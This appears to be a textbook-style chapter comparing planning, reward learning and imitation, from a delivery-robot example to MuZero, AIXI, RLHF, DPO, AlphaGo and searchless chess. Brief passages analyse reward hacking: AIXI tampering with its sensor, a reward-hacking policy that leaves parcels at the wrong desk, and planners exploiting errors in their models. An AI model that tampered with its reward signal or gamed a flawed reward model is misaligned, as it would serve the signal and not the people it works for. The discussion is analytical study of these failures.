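MuZero applies the representation function once, at the root of the search. It then applies the dynamics function to each action along a simulated path, without generating the observations that would follow. A path with predicted rewards r₁, r₂ and r₃ that ends in a state with predicted value v has a return of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³v. The search backs up this return in the same way that AlphaZero backs up its evaluations.

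Training adjusts all three functions together. It runs the model for five steps along a sequence of real actions and compares the predictions with what happened. The target for each reward is the reward MuZero received. The target for the value in board games is the final result. In video games, it is the rewards over the next several steps plus a later search's estimate of the rest. The target for the policy is the distribution of visits in the search that MuZero ran at that step.

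This training doesn't require the hidden state to match the real state of the world or to contain enough information to reconstruct an observation. A MuZero-style delivery robot would not need to predict the colour of the walls. It might also have no separate number for the parcel's condition, as long as it predicted reward correctly. An engineer could therefore struggle to define a utility function on its states, which Everitt and Hutter's utility agent requires. MuZero instead plans for predicted reward, like their reward agent.

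Another limitation of the original version is that its dynamics function gives only one next state for each action. In the delivery problem, it can't produce an open door in one simulation and a locked door in the next. The best it could do after "short cut" is a state with a predicted value of 0.74, which doesn't match any trip the robot will make. Schrittwieser and colleagues left random events to future work.

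Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested how much MuZero gained from longer searches after training. In Go, it kept improving with up to 10 seconds of search per move, about 100 times longer than during training, and it matched AlphaZero, which used the true rules. In Atari video games, performance improved only slightly with more simulations, levelled off at around 100 and then declined a little. The researchers think this is because the learned model is less accurate for Atari than for Go. MuZero also played Atari well with a single simulation, which uses the policy network alone to choose moves, so by the end of training the network had learned much of what searching would add.

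### AIXI, the uncomputable ideal

Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that plans perfectly in a world whose rules it doesn't know. At step t, having already taken some actions and received observations and rewards, it chooses the action

aₜ = arg max Σ … max Σ (rₜ + … + rₘ) Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)).

This equation uses the backward calculation from the delivery problem, with a maximum wherever the agent acts and a sum over every observation and reward it might then receive, up to the last step m. The brackets contain the total reward. The final sum supplies the weights. It covers every computer program q that, given the agent's actions as input, would produce the agent's past observations and rewards followed by the imagined future ones. A program of length ℓ(q) bits has a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), so AIXI favours simple explanations of its experience. A program three bits shorter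 than another counts eight times as much.

No computer can run AIXI, because some of the programs it considers never finish and no general method can identify all of them in advance. One approximation replaces the full look-ahead with a form of Monte Carlo tree search, and the set of all programs with a much smaller class of models. It learned to play simple games, such as a version of Pac-Man in which the player sees only part of the maze.

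AIXI is a useful reference point because it shows which problems remain when a planner has unlimited computing power and the widest possible set of hypotheses. It still maximises the reward signal it receives rather than anything about the world behind that signal. Like the reward agent, it would alter its sensor if it worked out that this would produce more reward than delivering parcels. The definition also assumes that the world affects the agent only through its observations and rewards, so AIXI can't properly represent the possibility that someone will damage or modify the machine it runs on. AIXI's behaviour also depends on the programming language used to measure the length of programs. Hutter and Jan Leike later showed that a bad choice of language undermines the main claims that AIXI is optimal.

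### How planners exploit errors in their models

Real planners work with models that are partly wrong. Suppose the delivery robot has exactly the client's utilities and searches without error, but its model puts the risk of dropping the parcel while running at 5% when it is really 50%. The robot then values running at 0.95 and walking at 0.9, so it plans to take the short cut and run. It predicts a value of 0.78 for this plan, but the true value is 0.42, less than it would have got by going the long way.

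Researchers call this model exploitation. *RENEW* (2026) describes it as finding transitions the model gets wrong and using them to reach high returns that don't carry over to the real environment. A robot can do this without knowing that the model is wrong, just by choosing the plan with the highest predicted value, for the same reason that the highest of ten noisy evaluations is usually too high.

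In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, Sommer and Schilling (2026) trained a planner inside a learned model and examined its failures on a task where a simulated robot arm had to pick up a cube and move it. The model predicted that the cube would stick to the arm even when the grasp missed it. Better aim therefore didn't improve the predicted outcome, and more searching in the same model couldn't have corrected the mistake.

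Underestimates are harder to notice than overestimates, because a planner chooses actions its model overrates and avoids those it underrates. The robot that believed the door was open only half the time took the long way and got 0.6 on every trip. This lost it an average of 0.14 per trip, but nothing visibly went wrong, and because it never tried the door, it never collected evidence against its belief.

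*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines a model as exploitable if it ranks two policies in the opposite order to reality. The delivery robot's model is exploitable because it scores running (0.78) above walking (0.74), while in reality walking is better (0.74 against 0.42). The paper proves that almost every imperfect model is exploitable if the set of policies considered contains all small variations on some policy, including random mixtures of actions. The only exceptions are models that rank all these policies exactly as reality does, and cases where all of them are equally good in the model or in reality.

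The theorem guarantees that a reversed pair exists, which is weaker than it may sound. The two policies might differ in value by a millionth, or both might be so bad that no planner would choose either. A second result concerns reversals large enough to matter. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model's probabilities for what follows any action are never off by more than δ in total. Then no pair of policies is reversed by more than ε on both sides as long as the effective planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

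½ [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, this comes to 11 steps, so a discount factor of 0.9, which gives a horizon of 10 steps, is safe, but 0.99, which gives a horizon of 100, may not be. To make a horizon of 100 safe, δ would have to be about 0.0001, so planning ten times further ahead requires a model about a hundred times more accurate.

Planners commonly plan only a few steps ahead and then plan again. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports that predicted and actual returns differed little for a planner of this kind, and suggests that the short horizon and constant replanning are likely reasons. It compared the returns on only one fairly simple task, swinging up a two-part pendulum. The paper also recommends using several models, which can reveal where the predictions are uncertain.

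Replanning helps when the robot can observe that a prediction was wrong before acting on it. A robot that expected an open door and finds it locked can make a new plan from there. But replanning doesn't correct a mistake about the next action. The robot that thinks running is safe will plan again in the hall, reach the same conclusion and run.

Correcting that kind of mistake means changing the model. Sommer and Schilling let their planner act, then trained the model further on the results, including the failed grasps, before retraining the planner. Success on the cube task rose from 92.7% to 95.0% with one model and from 85.3% to 93.3% with another. These figures overstate how well every method worked, because an arm that did nothing succeeded 56% of the time. As a share of the remaining 44%, success rose from 83% to 89% with the first model and from 67% to 85% with the second. False grasps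 became much rarer in the first model, but Sommer and Schilling report that the extra training reduced exploitation without eliminating it.

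## How examples and expert judgements guide behaviour

Planning needs a good model, and learning from reward needs many trips, some of which end with broken parcels. A builder who knows a courier can train the robot on that person's examples or judgements instead. This is supervised learning, which trains a network to reduce the loss between its outputs and the expert's labels.

What the network learns to reproduce depends on the kind of label the expert supplies:

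- **An action.** The builder records which action a the expert takes in each state s. The loss is −log π(a | s), which is small if the network gives the recorded action a high probability. The average loss is lowest when the network takes each action as often as the expert does in that state.
- **An evaluation.** The expert gives a number v for action a in state s, such as the utility to expect after taking it. The usual loss is (Q(s, a) − v)², which on average is lowest when Q(s, a) equals the mean of the expert's numbers.
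- **A comparison.** The expert looks at two outputs, A and B, and picks the better one. If the expert picks A, the loss is −log σ(r(A) − r(B)). Here r is a score that the network learns, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) turns a difference in scores into a probability. The average loss is lowest when this probability matches how often experts pick A.

### Behavioural cloning

Behavioural cloning trains a network to predict an expert's actions. Suppose the expert takes the short cut on seven of ten recorded trips. If the network gives the short cut probability p, its total loss for the choice at the start of these trips is −7 log p − 3 log(1 − p), which is 6.93 at p = 0.5, 6.11 at p = 0.7 and 7.65 at p = 0.9. Setting p to 0.9 would mean better deliveries, but its loss is higher than at 0.7 because it fits the records less well.

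A clone that samples from its probabilities earns 0.7 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.698, the same as the expert. A clone that always takes the most likely action earns 0.74, more than the expert, because it never goes the long way, which the expert sometimes does.

Taking the most likely action makes things worse if the expert is usually wrong. Suppose another expert always takes the short cut but runs on 60% of visits to the hall. The hall is then worth 0.66 and the short cut 0.548. A clone that takes the most likely action always runs and earns 0.42. The clone can't learn from the parcels the expert broke, because the labels record the expert's actions, not their results.

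When the action is a continuous quantity such as a steering angle, a simple network trained on squared error reproduces the expert's average action. If half the demonstrations pass a pillar on the left and half on the right, the average action steers straight into the pillar. Current robot systems typically use generative models instead, which are meant to capture the whole distribution of the demonstrator's actions (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026, *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*).

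### How errors compound

A clone learns only about states the expert visited. If the expert always goes the long way, the records contain no label for the hall. A clone that takes the short cut by mistake has learned nothing about what to do in the hall and may run as readily as walk, so the first mistake makes a second more likely.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the losses from an imitator's mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a system trained to copy an expert steers a robot down a corridor in 100 steps, with a 0.1% chance of a mistake at each step while it is in familiar states. It would average 0.1 wrong steps per trip if it always recovered at once, and about 4.9 if it never recovered. Doubling the corridor's length would raise the second figure to about 18.8. In general, for T steps and an error rate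 of ε on the expert's states, the extra loss compared with the expert is at most T²ε if the loss at each step is at most 1.

The best-known remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced. In its simplest form it works as follows:

1. Train a clone on the expert's trips.
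2. Let the clone act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the earlier examples, train a new clone on all of them, and go back to step 2.

In the delivery problem, the clone would sometimes wander into the hall, and the expert would label it "walk". Ross and colleagues prove that DAgger can bring the extra cost down to roughly uTε, where ε is now the error rate on the states that the clones reach. Here u is the most that one mistake can add to the cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to the task's length. But if the expert can't undo a mistake, such as breaking the parcel, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is then no better than before.

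DAgger was tested on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, with a human expert. A program trained only to copy the expert's laps kept falling off the track, however many laps it learned from, because the laps were much alike and didn't show how to recover from mistakes. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with one lap of training per round, the kart never fell off.

In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the consequences of its actions exactly. The clones received only features of the screen and a short history, and did no planning. The plain clone often got stuck against obstacles because the planner always jumped well before reaching them, so it had never demonstrated how to get away from one. DAgger's clones learned this from the planner's answers and covered about 3,000 of some 4,250 units of distance per stage.

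DAgger needs an expert who will keep answering questions, but *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still calls it a standard method. Without such an expert, continuous actions can make a clone's errors much worse. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that this can happen even in systems where small disturbances die out by themselves. A smooth, deterministic clone's errors in use can exceed its errors on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task.

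The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert's policy keeps its own system steady but destabilises the other, and the learner can't tell from the demonstrations which system it is in. The result applies to every algorithm that learns only from demonstrations and produces such a policy. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states avoid the problem. With discrete actions, such as the words of a sentence, error grows at most polynomially with length, and in some cases a suitable loss function removes the dependence on length.

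Robot builders commonly use action chunking, in which a policy predicts several actions from one observation and carries them out before taking another. Lazzati and colleagues report that nearly every large robot-training effort since 2023 has used it. They agree that chunking reduces compounding error, but question the usual explanation that it does so by leaving the policy fewer decisions to get wrong. On a benchmark of 90 simulated tasks, a policy that chose each action separately, from an observation several steps old, did at least as well as one that carried out whole chunks.

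### Learning the expert's evaluations

The cloning loss doesn't measure how bad a mistake is. Taking the wrong route leaves the delivery robot 0.14 worse off and running in the hall leaves it 0.4 worse off, but the loss for giving the expert's action a low probability is the same in both places. Evaluations contain this information. If the expert rates the short cut 0.74, the long way 0.6, walking 0.9 and running 0.5, a network that reproduces these numbers and picks the highest-rated action in each place will follow the best policy. This works even if the expert takes the long way on most trips, as long as the expert's judgement is better than their habits. Researchers have trained chess networks this way on a chess engine's evaluations.

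An action's estimated value depends on whose behaviour is assumed to follow it. *Curriculum-Based Neighborhood Sampling For Sequence Prediction* (2018) describes AggreVaTe, an extension of DAgger that minimises the expert's cost-to-go, which is the cost incurred if the expert takes over after the learner's action. For an expert who always runs in halls, the short cut is worth 0.42. A network trained on this expert's values would take the long way, even if the robot itself would have walked.

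A network with a low loss on evaluations can still make bad choices. Suppose the true values are 0.74 for the short cut and 0.60 for the long way. A network that rates them 0.66 and 0.68 is off by only 0.08 each time but picks the wrong route. One that rates them 0.94 and 0.40 is off by 0.2 each time but picks the right one.

### Butlin's argument about agency

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), the philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that reinforcement learning produces agents and supervised learning doesn't, using "agent" in a narrower sense than the textbook one. He starts from Fred Dretske's theory, in which a system acts when it has learned to respond to a feature of its environment through an internal state that indicates that feature. The image classifier AlexNet meets this condition because it has learned to output "panda" when an internal pattern indicates a panda,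 but it doesn't seem to pursue anything.

Butlin therefore adds that the learning process must be sensitive to the instrumental value of outputs, meaning what an output contributes to later success by changing the inputs that follow. Q-learning meets this condition because it raises the value of the short cut because of what the robot can do in the hall. Supervised learning doesn't meet it, since the feedback gives the correct output for the current input and the update doesn't depend on what comes next.

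Butlin thinks that agency depends on a system's history. A reinforcement learner therefore remains an agent after its developers freeze it, because its outputs still result from the right kind of learning. (Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, frozen policies generally aren't agents.) A planner whose programmer supplied the model isn't an agent, because it hasn't learned. A supervised copy of a reinforcement learner isn't an agent either, even if it behaves identically, because it has a different history.

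A network trained on action values is a harder case than a clone. Suppose a Q-learning robot has learned the values 0.74, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5, and an engineer trains a second robot to reproduce them by supervised learning. Both robots hold the same four numbers and choose the action with the higher number in each state. Butlin says that in a supervised copy, instrumental value is merely an interpretation we put on the function it was trained to match. That seems right for a clone that stores only "short cut" and "walk", but it is less convincing for the second robot, because its number for the short cut summarises what happens later and its program uses the number as that summary. If the engineer changes the 0.6 to 0.8 in both robots, both switch to the long way.

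Butlin's distinction identifies a difference in what counts as a mistake. Suppose both robots rate running at 0.95. For the Q-learner this is an error, and more trips would correct it. If the expert also labelled running 0.95, the supervised robot's rating is correct by the standard of its training, and more training on the same labels would not change it.

Butlin counts Monte Carlo control as reinforcement learning that produces agents. This method estimates an action's value by averaging the returns that followed it. That is the same as minimising squared error on the returns, so a supervised learning program could do this step. Reinforcement learning and supervised learning can therefore share a loss. They differ because in reinforcement learning the labels come from real consequences, and the robot acts on its new estimates and collects more labels. Butlin's argument is thus a reasonable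 account of how a system can come to have standards of success that reach beyond single outputs, but it gives much less reason to expect a supervised system to behave less purposefully than the system it copies.

Butlin also denies that language models trained only to predict text are agents. During that training, their predictions don't affect the text they are given next. Their output becomes their input only when someone uses them to generate text. But developers usually train language models further, often on human preferences.

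### From comparisons to a reward model

The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes three stages. Developers first train the model on good examples of the task, which is a form of cloning. They then ask people to compare pairs of the model's answers, and use the comparison loss to train a second network, the reward model. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to make answers that the reward model scores highly more likely.

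The comparison loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that people pick A over B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)). If people prefer an on-time parcel to a late one 90% of the time, the scores should differ by log 9, or about 2.2. If they always prefer it, the loss keeps falling however far apart the scores move. The scores therefore depend on how consistently people choose, which isn't the same as how strong their preference is. Every client might prefer "early" to "on time" even if the gap in utility is only 0.1. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard gamble would measure that gap, but comparisons between the two outcomes don't.

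Comparisons also don't determine the zero point of the scores, which can differ from prompt to prompt. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding the same number to the scores of all answers to one prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences or the best policy.

### The KL penalty

The last stage doesn't maximise the score alone. For each prompt, it looks for the policy π that maximises

Σ π(a) r(a) − β KL(π, π₀),

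where a is an answer and π₀ is the reference policy, usually the model from the first stage. The penalty is the same Kullback–Leibler divergence as in the analysis of AlphaZero's search, here with the new policy first, and β sets its weight.

*EXACT* (2026) derives the solution in a few lines. At the maximum, a small shift of probability from one answer to another must gain nothing, so

r(a) − β log(π(a) / π₀(a))

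has to be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives

π(a) = π₀(a) exp(r(a) / β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The policy is the reference policy, tilted towards answers with higher scores.

In this example, the reference is the clone that chose the short cut 70% of the time, and the rewards for the two routes are 0.74 and 0.6.

| Policy | Probability of the short cut | Expected utility |
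|---|---|---|
| Clone | 0.70 | 0.698 |
| β = 1 | 0.73 | 0.702 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.727 |
| β = 0.01 | over 0.999 | 0.740 |

Only the ratio r/β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. As β approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring answers, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that these include only answers to which the reference gives a nonzero probability, so if the clone never took the short cut, no reward would make the new policy take it.

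A smaller β would always be better if the reward were perfect, but the reward model learned from a limited set of answers and may be badly wrong about others. Suppose the reference has a 0.1% chance of leaving the parcel at the wrong desk, and the reward model mistakenly scores this at 1.5. The new policy makes this mistake 0.2% of the time with β = 1, and 72% of the time with β = 0.1. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the same trade-off: a small β can lead to reward hacking and less varied answers, while a large one limits the gains in reward.

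RLHF is supervised learning followed by reward maximisation. The reward model is a separate component that people can inspect, but in the standard method the finished language model acts without it, as do other policies trained on reward.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the reward model. Solving the formula above for the reward gives

r(a) = β log(π(a) / π₀(a)) + β log Z.

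In the example with β = 0.1, the short cut's probability rose from 0.70 to 0.904 and the long way's fell from 0.30 to 0.096. The first term is then 0.026 for the short cut and −0.114 for the long way. The difference is 0.14, which equals the difference between the two utilities. The unknown Z cancels because it is the same for both routes.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, puts this expression into the comparison loss. If somebody prefers answer A to answer B, the loss is

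−log σ(β log(π(A) / π₀(A)) − β log(π(B) / π₀(B))).

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on a fixed set of comparisons between two answers. It makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other, with larger changes where the model currently ranks the pair in the wrong order. It requires neither a separate reward model nor new answers during training. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of texts better than reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with a common policy-gradient algorithm, and did as well or better at summaries and single-turn dialogue.

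Murphy covers DPO under reinforcement learning for language models, while *From Approximation to Emergence* calls its loss supervised. Both descriptions are defensible, since the loss is an ordinary classification loss and is derived from a reward-maximisation problem. But the penalty in that problem, weighted by β, can fail to restrain the result. If people prefer the short cut in every comparison, the DPO loss keeps falling until the short cut's probability reaches 1, whatever the value of β.

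The DPO paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", is true in a weak sense. Any policy that gives some probability to everything the reference can produce defines an implicit reward, β log(π / π₀), for which it is the best policy. This holds even for a policy made by adding random noise to the reference network. As with the utility function that rewards each twitch of a wired robot, the existence of such a reward doesn't show that the model contains or pursues it. The implicit reward is informative after DPO because training fitted it to people's choices.

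### Asking for a return

The Decision Transformer, which Lili Chen, Kevin Lu and colleagues introduced in 2021, is another mixture. It learns from recorded episodes that include rewards. At each step the network receives the recent states and actions and the return-to-go, which is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the episode. It is trained to predict the recorded action, as in cloning. The user then enters a desired return, and the network produces the actions that went with such returns in the records. After each step, the program subtracts the reward just received from the desired return.

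Murphy places this kind of method under offline reinforcement learning, which learns from stored data without making new trips. The network never compares actions by their value. Unlike an ordinary clone, though, it has a number that works somewhat like a goal, and the user can change that number without retraining. When trained on records from the expert who takes the short cut 70% of the time, the network takes the long way if the user requests 0.6, and takes the short cut and walks if the user requests 0.9. The second plan averages only 0.74 because the door is sometimes locked.

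Asking the network for a higher return can produce a worse plan. Suppose the records also include trips on which the expert ran in the hall. The only trips that scored 1 are those on which the expert ran and, by luck, didn't drop the parcel. A network asked for a return of 1 therefore takes the short cut and runs, which earns 0.42 on average, less than the long way. Given enough of the same records, Q-learning would find the policy worth 0.74, because it estimates the value of running by averaging over both the early deliveries and the broken parcels.

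## The three methods compared, from a delivery robot to Go and chess

None of the three names fits the Decision Transformer well, because it learns from recorded rewards, is trained like a clone and is given a target reward when it acts. "Reward maximisation" and "supervised guidance" describe where a system's training signal comes from, while "predictive planning" describes how the system chooses its actions. A program can therefore learn from reward and also plan, as MuZero does, or learn from a planner's moves without ever planning, as the Super Mario clones do.

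It also matters where the system keeps its evaluation, meaning the information that makes one result or action count as better than another.

| System | What it learns from | Does it predict outcomes when it acts? | Where the evaluation is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning robot | rewards from its own trips | no | in its table of action values |
| Policy-gradient robot | rewards from its own trips | no | outside the robot, in the reward |
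| Planning robot | nothing, if the engineer supplies the model | yes | in its stored utilities |
| Clone | an expert's actions | no | with the expert |
| Network trained on an expert's ratings | the expert's numbers | no | in the numbers it has learned |
| MuZero | rewards and its own searches | yes | in learned predictions of reward and value |

The last column is a fairly good guide to what an engineer has to do when the goal changes.

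### When the goal changes

Suppose the planning robot, the Q-learning robot and a clone have all settled on the short cut. The client then becomes more patient, which raises the utility of a late delivery from 0.6 to 0.85. The long way is now worth 0.85, while the short cut is still worth 0.74.

The engineer edits one number in the planning robot, and it goes the long way on its next trip.

The Q-learning robot has to experience the new reward. With a step size of 0.5, it needs two trips the long way, which raise that route's value from 0.6 to 0.725 and then to 0.7875. It makes these trips only when it experiments, or when it happens to meet a locked door that lowers the short cut's value below the long way's.

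The clone doesn't learn from rewards, so somebody has to tell the expert about the client's new preferences, record new trips and train the clone again. If the old records hold 700 trips by the short cut and 300 by the long way, and the engineer adds the new trips to them, a clone that takes the most likely action will switch to the long way only after 401 new examples. Discarding the old records would make it switch sooner, but it would also remove every label for what to do in the hall, which the expert no longer enters. Those labels are still correct.

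Psychologists who study animal learning devised this kind of test, which they call outcome revaluation. A rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food less attractive, for instance by letting the rat eat its fill, and offers the lever again without delivering any food. If the rat presses less, it is using what it knows about the food, because it has had no chance to learn that pressing now leads to a less attractive result. Psychologists call this behaviour goal-directed. If the rat presses as much as before, they call the pressing a habit.

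Withholding the food is an important part of the design. With the delivery robots, the difference between the planner and the Q-learner shows on the first trip after the change. Over a few hundred trips both change route, and an observer could take them for the same kind of machine.

### When the world changes

If "late" goes back to 0.6 and the door is open only 40% of the time, the shortcut is worth 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42, so the robots should go the long way.

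In the planning robot's model, the door is still open 80% of the time. The robot therefore calculates 0.74 for the short cut, as before, and keeps taking it even though its utilities are correct and explicit.

A planner can update its model, but this takes time too. Suppose it estimates the probability that the door is open from all 100 of its past trips, and the door was open on 80 of them. The estimate has to fall below 62.5% before the robot changes route, which takes about 78 more trips. With a step size of 0.5, the Q-learning robot will probably switch much sooner, because a single locked door is enough. With a step size of 0.01, its value for the short cut would take about 58 trips, on average, to fall below 0.6.

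The Q-learner also did better here than in the first test because this change affected the route it was already taking, whereas the change in the client's preferences affected a route it was avoiding. The clone again depends on the expert to notice the locked doors and record new trips.

So the planner's advantage is limited to adapting at once when someone edits the number that changed. The engineer can find that number because the program stores utilities and probabilities separately, whereas a Q-value combines them.

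### AlphaGo

AlphaGo, a Go program built by DeepMind, used all three methods. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how its parts learned and what each contributed.

Training began with behavioural cloning. A policy network learned to predict the moves of strong human players from about 30 million positions on an online Go server. On positions it hadn't seen, it predicted the human move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system from another group.

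A copy of this network then learned from reward with the REINFORCE algorithm, playing against its own earlier versions. It got +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end of the game. After about 1.3 million games, played in a single day, the copy won more than 80% of its games against the original. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program, although Pachi ran 100,000 simulations per move and the network did no search.

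AlphaGo also needed a way to evaluate unfinished positions, so a separate value network learned to predict the winner when the reward-trained policy played both sides. Training such a network on complete human games had failed because successive positions differ by one stone but share the same result, and the network memorised the results. Its error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. Silver and colleagues instead generated 30 million games of self-play and took one position from each, which gave errors of 0.226 in training and 0.234 on new positions. The value network was trained by supervised regression, but its labels came from the results of games rather than from an expert, so it can fairly be called either "supervised" or "reward-based".

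During a game, Monte Carlo tree search combined these parts. A policy network supplied the prior probability of each move. The program evaluated a new position by averaging the value network's estimate and the result of one fast playout. The playouts used a simpler policy that predicted human moves 24.2% of the time but chose a move in 2 microseconds, compared with 3 milliseconds for the policy network.

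The next table gives the strength of several versions on the Elo scale, where a lead of 230 points means winning about 79% of games.

| Version of AlphaGo | Elo |
|---|---|
| Full program | 2890 |
| Search with policy network and playouts, no value network | 2416 |
| Search with policy and value networks, no playouts | 2177 |
| Search with value network and playouts, simple move patterns instead of the policy network | 2077 |
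| Policy network alone, no search | 1517 |

Every part helped, and the largest gap is between the full program and the cloned policy playing alone.

AlphaGo's search worked better with priors from the cloned policy than with priors from the reward-trained policy, even though the reward-trained policy had won four out of five games against the cloned one when both played without search. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because humans choose a varied set of promising moves, while training on reward concentrates on the single best one. A search needs several candidates to compare. The value network, however, gave better evaluations when it was trained on games played by the reward-trained policy, so that policy influenced the finished program only through the value network.

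Accuracy could mislead in a similar way. The 57.0% figure comes from a large network that averaged its predictions over eight rotations and reflections of the board. The network AlphaGo used in matches was right 55.4% of the time. The more accurate network won 69% of games between the two when both chose moves directly, but only 5% when each guided AlphaGo's search. It took about 55 milliseconds per evaluation instead of 5, so the search could examine far fewer positions.

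The full program won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to nil, the first time a program had beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap. (In five faster, informal games played the same week, the score was 3–2.)

AlphaGo would have only partly passed the changed-goal test. Suppose DeepMind had decided that it should win by as many points as possible. A playout ends with a final score, so a programmer could have quickly changed how the program valued playouts. The value network would still have predicted who would win, regardless of the margin, until it was retrained. The priors would still have come from people trying to win by any margin. Only the part of AlphaGo's evaluation that was calculated during each game, rather than stored beforehand, would have adapted at once.

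### What AlphaGo Zero removed

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a successor that learned without human games. AlphaGo Zero started from random play. It also did without several other parts of AlphaGo:

- the handcrafted inputs, such as whether a move would capture stones;
- the separate policy and value networks, which became one network with two outputs;
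- the playouts.

The rules of Go and the tree search remained.

In each position of a self-play game, the program ran a search of 1,600 simulations, guided by the current network, and chose its move according to how often the search had visited each option. Training then reduced the loss

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a),

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here z is the result of the game and v the result the network predicted, π(a) is move a's share of the visits and p(a) the probability the network gave it.

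The second term is the cloning loss with the program's own search in place of the human expert. This works because the search usually picks stronger moves than the network alone. When a search corrects a wrong prior, training moves the prior towards the corrected value, so the next search starts from a better guess and can improve on it. As in DAgger, the labels are for situations that the learner itself reaches, but here the expert also improves with the learner. The only outside information is the rules, which also determine who won.

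After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. After 72 hours and up to 4.9 million games of self-play, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict human moves. That network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day.

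The 100–0 score doesn't measure how much learning from human games weakened AlphaGo, because the two programs differed in too many other ways. In a separate comparison, a more modern type of network added over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison because it used the same algorithm and architecture as AlphaGo Zero, but also used human games and handcrafted inputs. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it by 89 games to 11. This is good evidence that a program can reach this level without human examples, but weaker evidence that the examples do harm.

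Even after training, AlphaGo Zero played much better with search. The larger version had a rating of 5,185 with five seconds per move, while its network alone, playing the move it gave the highest probability, had a rating of 3,055. That network was still nearly as strong as the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, which had a rating of 3,144 with its search running on 176 graphics processors. After two more years of engineering, the network's weights stored much of what the earlier program had to compute during a game.

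### Chess without search

If a network can learn so much of a search's skill by imitating it, a large enough network might not need the search at all. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues tested this in chess in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion labels, each an estimated chance of winning, and would have taken a single processor about 24 years.

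They then trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, to predict the label from the position and the move. To play, the program runs the network on every legal move, about 30 in a typical position, and picks the one with the highest predicted chance of winning. The delivery robot that learned an expert's ratings used the same method on a much smaller scale. Memorising the answers wouldn't be enough, since almost every game soon reaches a position that isn't in the training data.

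The ratings below come from a tournament between the programs. The last column gives the share of 10,000 chess puzzles that each program solved in full. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program based on AlphaZero's design.

| Player | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 270 million parameters, no search | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy network only | 1777 | 56.1% |
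| AlphaZero, value network only | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations per move | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, policy network only | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network only | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations per move | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds for each legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish, 1.5 seconds per position | 2935 | 100.0% |

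The transformer plays far better than either of AlphaZero's networks without search and almost matches the complete AlphaZero on puzzles. But it is 412 Elo points behind the version of Stockfish that labelled its training data. Under the usual Elo formula, that version would score about 91% against the transformer. Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether a larger network would close this gap.

The two versions of Stockfish take about the same time per position, but the one that produced the labels is 224 points weaker because it had to spend 50 milliseconds on every move, including hopeless ones. The other could concentrate on the moves that mattered, and choosing what to examine is a large part of what a search contributes.

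The networks in the table differ in size and inputs as well as in training, so the table does not show whether supervised learning or reward works better. Leela's value network, which learned from self-play, beats the transformer without search. AlphaZero's network has only 27.6 million parameters, a tenth as many as the large transformer. The smallest transformer, with 9 million, had a rating of 2025, close to that of AlphaZero's value network. AlphaZero and Leela also receive the history of the game, while the transformer receives little more than the current position. Ruoss and colleagues say that some conclusions hold only within their own family of models.

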